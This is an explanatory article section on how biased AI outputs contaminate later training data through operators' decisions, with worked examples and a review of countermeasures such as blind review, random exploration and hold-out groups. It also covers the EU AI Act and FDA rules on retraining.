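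If someone asks for comfort after a death and would like an answer that mentions faith, but every answer they are shown is secular, they can only record which secular answer is best. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one that expressed traditional values. Standard training methods could not learn preferences for such values from these sets, even though the models could produce suitable answers when asked for variety.

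The data don't record the missing preference, just as they don't record whether refused loan applicants would have repaid, so the next chatbot isn't trained to offer the answer that would reveal it. Zhang and colleagues did not follow the process through successive versions, so their results show how an existing bias could persist, but not that it grows. Hiring more religious raters would not be enough to correct the bias, because they would be choosing from the same secular answers.

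## Detecting and interrupting the loop

A safeguard helps only if it acts on the step where bias enters the loop. More varied raters can't choose an answer that a chatbot never offers, and confirming that a patient died won't show that doctors wrongly withheld treatment. An organisation can intervene when operators read an output, when it records their decisions, when it turns those records into labels, and when it chooses which cases to learn from. It can also change how it trains the next model and how it tests that model before release.

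### Judging before seeing the output

The earliest safeguard is to have operators record a provisional judgement before they see the model's output. Suppose a bank's model flags 300 payments by customers with local-sounding names and 300 by customers with foreign-sounding names. Before seeing the flags, investigators call 100 payments in each group fraudulent. After seeing them, they change their verdict from "legitimate" to "fraud" on 40 payments in the first group and 100 in the second. Comparing the two sets of verdicts shows that investigators adopted the model's verdict in 20% of disagreements about the first group and 50% of those about the second. A supervisor who saw only the final totals of 140 and 200 frauds might conclude that the model was better at catching fraud by customers with foreign-sounding names.

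The bank can also train its next model on the provisional verdicts, which the current output could not have influenced. But it would then lose the corrections investigators made when the model rightly changed their minds. Judging cases twice also takes time, although a random tenth of cases may be enough to estimate adoption rates.

The method fails if operators enter a careless first guess because they know the score is coming, or if they see only flagged cases and can infer the output from that. It also can't remove a bias that operators have already learned, as the first answers in the sad-face experiment showed.

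Training and screen design can make it easier for people to disagree with a model when they have good reason. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could catch some wrong scores because they had the caller's account and the county's records, so a useful display makes such evidence easy to find. Asking people for a short reason when they agree with the model, as well as when they override it, removes one incentive to agree. General warnings about AI errors have had mixed results in experiments, and explanations of a model's answers can increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

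Retraining can undo what operators have learned about when to trust a model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who sees two patients with the same relevant symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets a different diagnosis from the model for each. Nothing on the screen explains the change, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Hatherley cites experimental work in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people and models working together, until people adjusted to the new version.

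Verdicts recorded soon after an update may therefore be especially poor training data. Developers can tell operators what has changed, or favour a new version that stays right where the old one was right. But if the old version only appeared right because of contaminated labels, the second option would preserve its errors.

### Recording what the operator saw

A useful decision log records the model's version and output, the time the operator saw the output, any provisional judgement, the final decision and the reason for it. In medicine, it should also record the treatment. Without the first few items, nobody can later tell which cases the model influenced.

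Even basic records of how a model is used can help a team interpret changes in its performance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, the model typically flagged 19 patients for every one who went on to have such an episode. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136. The hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the figure was 22. A team that didn't know about the change might have retrained a model that was working much as before.

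Other changes are harder to interpret. At the same hospital, readmissions may have started to fall below the number that another model predicted. Davis and colleagues note that either care could have improved or the model could have become less accurate. A log of what staff did in response to each prediction would narrow the possibilities, but couldn't show what would have happened without the prediction.

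Logs also depend on operators knowing and reporting why they acted. A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation with the words "flight risk", which might reflect evidence or a stereotype. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that nobody can say exactly how much a surgical risk score influenced a decision to operate. They add that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record such interventions directly. Even a complete log only identifies suspect cases, and in the simulation of intensive care models, fixes that relied on such records worked unevenly.

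### Blind review and independent outcomes

The earlier example of two identical groups shows what blind review can reveal if the second expert sees neither the model's output nor the first operator's verdict. The model flagged 280 cases in each group, of which 100 were truly positive. Operators recorded 55% of the flagged cases as positive in group A and 87% in group B. Suppose blind reviewers recognise every true positive and wrongly accept 20% of the other flagged cases in both groups. In a random sample of 50 flagged cases from each group, they would find about 24 positives per group, while operators would have recorded about 28 in group A and 44 in group B. A sample this small can't establish that reviewers and operators differ in group A, but the difference in group B is far too large to be chance.

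An organisation could repeat Schroeder and colleagues' comparison on a small share of its own cases, showing the model's output to some reviewers and not to others. It could then train and test the next model using only the labels from reviewers who had not seen the output.

The audit's main drawback is the expert time it requires. Reviewers need to see some cases that the model didn't flag, because if they saw only flagged cases they would know its output even when it was hidden from them. If they share a prejudice that predates the model, they will agree with its biased verdicts and the audit won't detect the bias. Reviewers who have used the model for years may have absorbed its errors, so an organisation that wants a clean comparison has to keep some experts away from the model from the start.

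Independent evidence, such as a biopsy result or a survey of crime victims, is better still if it is equally available for all groups. But it can't show whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that an operator refused, or how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. To address those problems, an organisation has to change how it collects data.

### Random exploration

Random exploration means making a small share of decisions at random to observe outcomes that the usual decisions would prevent. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 40% of applicants below its cut-off would default. The lender usually refuses them all, but it lends to 50 chosen at random from 1,000 such applicants. If 10 default, the true rate is probably closer to 20%. When the lender retrains the model, it counts each of the 50 as 20 applicants, because each had a one in twenty chance of selection.

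The selection has to be random, because if loan officers choose the 50 applicants who seem most reliable, the labels are selective again. The lender also has to accept some losses, and borrowers who default may be worse off than if it had refused them. This makes exploration easier to defend for small loans than for large ones, and rules it out where a wrong decision could be fatal.

Public bodies can often test a model harmlessly by checking some cases that it rates as low risk. The Dutch benefits office trained its model partly on randomly chosen applications. Police could likewise send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, which would show whether their records reflect crime or past patrols. However, this wouldn't correct for officers who search people more readily in areas they believe to be dangerous.

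### Hold-out groups

A hold-out group consists of people for whom operators receive no score. Unlike exploration, which randomises the decision itself, a hold-out randomises only whether the operator sees the score, and the operator still makes the decision. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for medical risk scores. Doctors treat held-out patients as they would if the score didn't exist, and developers train the next version only on data from those patients.

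Suppose a score gives each of 1,000 similar patients a 50% risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the score for 900 of them and arrange extra help. They don't see it for the other 100, who are chosen at random.

| | Patients | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the score | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Held out | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

A model retrained on all patients would learn a risk of 32%, which might lead doctors to think that these patients no longer need much help. Among the held-out patients, whose doctors did not see the score, the risk is still 50%, so showing doctors the score lowered it by 20 points. If the patients had become healthier for other reasons, the rate would have fallen to 30% in both groups. Comparing the groups therefore distinguishes the model's influence from ordinary drift, which is impossible from the overall rate alone.

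The same comparison can expose unequal treatment. If the rate among held-out patients is 50% in each of two social groups, but showing doctors the score lowers it to 30% in one group and only 45% in the other, doctors' responses to the score help the first group more. A model retrained on all patients would then predict a higher risk for the second group, even though the two groups have the same rate when doctors don't see the score.

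Developers can't get the same information from patients whose doctors saw a score and did nothing. Doctors usually have a reason for not treating a high-risk patient, such as frailty or signs of recovery, so these patients differ from other high-risk patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore insist that organisations create the hold-out deliberately.

### How many people to hold out

A larger hold-out gives a more accurate new score but leaves more people without one in the meantime. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

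k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

N is the number of people, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost for a person whose doctor uses a score trained on n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls more and more slowly, so under fairly general conditions the total cost is lowest at some intermediate n.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, they estimated that the best hold-out would contain about 10,000 of the 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. Their figures imply at most a few dozen extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out. They used synthetic data because they had no access to the score's original data, so the figures are an illustration of the method and not a policy recommendation.

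They also prove that hold-outs do relatively less harm as the population grows. If the population is 1,000 times as large, the harm from imperfect scores rises about 100-fold with a well-chosen hold-out and update schedule, but at least 1,000-fold if developers either never update the score or retrain it on everyone. The proof assumes that true risks keep changing gradually and unpredictably, and that more accurate scores do more good.

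A hold-out sized best for the average patient may be too small to protect minorities. About 2.4% of pregnancies in the example lead to pre-eclampsia, so 10,000 held-out women would include about 240 cases. A group that makes up 5% of the population would contribute only about 12 of those cases, too few to show much about how the score affects that group. An organisation concerned about bias would need to hold out more people, or a larger share of small groups, which raises another question of fairness.

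Hold-outs also fail if operators learn the score's pattern and apply it to people without a score. If doctors have learned an unfair pattern from the model, the bias will affect both groups of patients, so comparing the groups won't reveal it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider such learning a minor problem because they treat a lasting change in doctors' behaviour as another form of drift, which is reasonable if the only aim is an accurate forecast. Assigning each doctor only to held-out patients or only to scored ones would help, as long as the doctors in the hold-out hadn't already used the model.

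### The ethics of withholding a score

The obvious objection to a hold-out is that it denies some patients a tool believed to help them. Doctors are supposed to act in each patient's interest, and a patient who knew a score was available would probably want the doctor to see it. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that the usual defence of randomised trials, that doctors don't yet know which treatment is better, doesn't apply. A hospital normally keeps a score in use because it believes the score is useful.

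Proponents of hold-out sets reply that held-out patients can still get every treatment and that their doctors can still assess the risk without the score. They also argue that the alternatives cause harm. A score that is never updated becomes outdated, and one retrained on all patients may underestimate the danger to those the earlier score helped most. An inaccurate score can harm every later patient, whereas a hold-out limits the harm to a small group.

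If a hospital system holds out only patients who consent, a score trained on their data may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer, because volunteers may differ from other patients. The system could instead hold out whole clinics or regions at random. Patients in the same place would then receive the same standard of care, though where they live would determine whether they benefit from the score. Simple random selection of patients gives the most representative data, but withholds the score from people who never agreed to go without it.

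Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out, which withholds a model's output for some patients, is defensible depends on the danger to those patients. They consider one defensible for Scotland's emergency admission score, since the score covers the year ahead and doctors use it as one consideration among many. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, they say withholding alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics even with consent. This leaves a gap, because staff will act more on urgent warnings, and the success of those warnings will distort the data more.

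James Liley and Louis Aslett helped develop the method and also co-wrote this ethical analysis, so it isn't an outside assessment. They and their co-authors concede that holding people out without their consent could damage trust in the health service, and that hold-outs are not yet standard practice.

### Predicting the result of each action

Where a hold-out is unacceptable, developers can try to account for treatment in the model itself. An ordinary model estimates how likely an outcome is for patients like this one, given however doctors happened to treat them. Prediction under intervention estimates the outcome under each possible action:

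P(Y = 1 | X, do(T = t))

The term do(T = t) means that the doctor gives treatment t regardless of what they would otherwise have chosen. In the life-support example, such a model would give two survival estimates, 18% with the machine and 0% without it, instead of the single estimate of 9%. A doctor could then see that the treatment was worth offering.

The difficulty is that doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose 200 patients have the following results.

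| | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The treatment seems harmful overall because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. A model that takes severity into account predicts 30% mortality if everyone receives the treatment and 50% if no one does. But if doctors judged severity by eye and didn't record it, the model would wrongly predict that the treatment increases mortality. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

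Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models are best trained on data from randomised trials, and that those trained on ordinary records depend on strong assumptions that may not hold in another hospital. The models also need examples of each treatment for each kind of patient. If doctors have refused life support to every transplant recipient for five years, recent records contain no evidence of how it would affect such patients.

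Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also mention fixing in advance what doctors must do at each score. This makes the model's effect easier to calculate but prevents doctors from using their own judgment, including to correct the model's mistakes. Neither method repairs labels that are an operator's opinion, such as a fraud verdict. Davis and colleagues warned in 2022 that updating on data shaped by a successful tool could remove the signals that made it useful, and that hospitals still lacked updating methods for handling this.

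### Testing the operator and the model together

Before release, hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which staff don't see its predictions. The trial shows whether the software works with live data. It also measures each group's error rates before the model can influence anyone, a record that organisations often lack later. But it can't reveal the feedback loop, because staff who can't see the predictions can't over-trust them, ignore them for one group or change an outcome because of them.

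A cluster-randomised trial gives the model to some wards, hospitals or teams and not to others, then compares what happens to the people in their care. This measures the combined effect of the model and its operators. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial of a score for emergency admissions. The trial used a stepped design, in which sites start using a tool in random order until all of them have it. Balcarcel and colleagues regard randomised trials as the best evidence but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The results may also not apply to hospitals with different patients or habits.

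An ordinary trial also usually tests only one version of the tool. To observe feedback, researchers would have to continue the trial through several updates and keep data from sites that used the tool separate from data from sites that didn't. They could then train a model on each set of data and compare how the two models treat the same people. The Los Angeles policing trial couldn't do this because data from both kinds of patrol went into the same files. The comparison is harder in a stepped design because every site eventually gets the tool.

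An easier check is to test every version of the model on the same cases. Bilionis and colleagues tested each version on a fixed tenth of their patients as well as on each new batch, and counted how many predictions flipped between versions. A change in results on the fixed cases shows that the model has changed, while a change only on new cases may reflect a change in the world. The check can detect feedback only if no version of the model has influenced the fixed cases' labels. The fixed cases also become less representative over time, so an organisation has to replenish them from blind review or hold-outs.

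### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with feedback loops and automation bias in separate articles. *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. They must be designed to eliminate or minimise the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and any loops that remain need suitable countermeasures. *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, must enable the people overseeing it to be aware of automation bias.

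*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects working conditions and design as causes of over-reliance, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. The experiments support the first criticism. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, most participants noticed errors in the AI's advice, and many still repeated them. Making operators aware of over-reliance also does little to help people when operators ignore correct alarms about them.

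Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the law firm Garrigues gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

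Some of the loops described earlier will remain outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits but exempts software for detecting financial fraud. Deman (2026) explains that general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have largely separate rules. Deman also uses "emergent bias" differently, to mean bias that arises when several AI systems interact, so a legal text that mentions the term may not be about operators.

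### Systems retrained between versions

Many models don't learn while in use. Instead, developers retrain them in-house on several months of records and release a new version. It is unclear whether such a system "continues to learn" under Article 15. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the feedback duty as applying specifically to online learning, where a model keeps updating itself as data arrive. For offline models, which developers train once and never update, they argue that the general duty to remain accurate throughout a system's life may still require providers to deal with feedback.

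Periodic retraining fits neither description. On a narrow reading, the explicit duty doesn't apply because each version is fixed while in use. On a broad reading, it applies because the system learns from one version to the next, and a provider shouldn't be able to avoid the duty by updating monthly instead of continuously. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the bias comes from reusing the outputs, not from how quickly the model is updated, but the wording is ambiguous.

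The European Commission's *Article 10* narrows the gap by requiring an examination of data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This requirement applies to the data regardless of when the system learns, so it should cover the training set for each new version. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that bias can arise when systems are used in real-world settings and can gradually increase, according to the AI Act Explorer. The duty to look for bias in the data therefore probably covers systems retrained offline, but it is less clear that the duty to prevent the loop does.

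A provider could examine a dataset carefully and find no sign of contamination, because the operators' verdicts serve as both the labels and the test. To detect it, the provider would need provisional judgements, blind reviews or hold-outs from the organisation that uses the system. Deman notes that these organisations have their own duties during use, including human oversight and monitoring data quality. But the articles on feedback and bias don't name any of these three methods, so a lot will depend on the technical standards that spell out the duties.

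American rules on medical AI deal with updates between versions more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the planned changes, how it will test them and their expected effects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new application. According to Bilionis and colleagues, manufacturers report retraining few approved AI devices after release, so there is little public evidence of how such plans work.

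A plan protects against feedback only if it specifies suitable data. If it lets the manufacturer retrain and test a sepsis model on records of patients whom the model's alarms helped save, the new version could pass every test and still underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned that bias from updating could go undetected under an earlier version of the American approach. A hospital that notices the problem may have no remedy except to switch the model off. Davis and colleagues report that licences for commercial models can forbid local retraining or recalibration.
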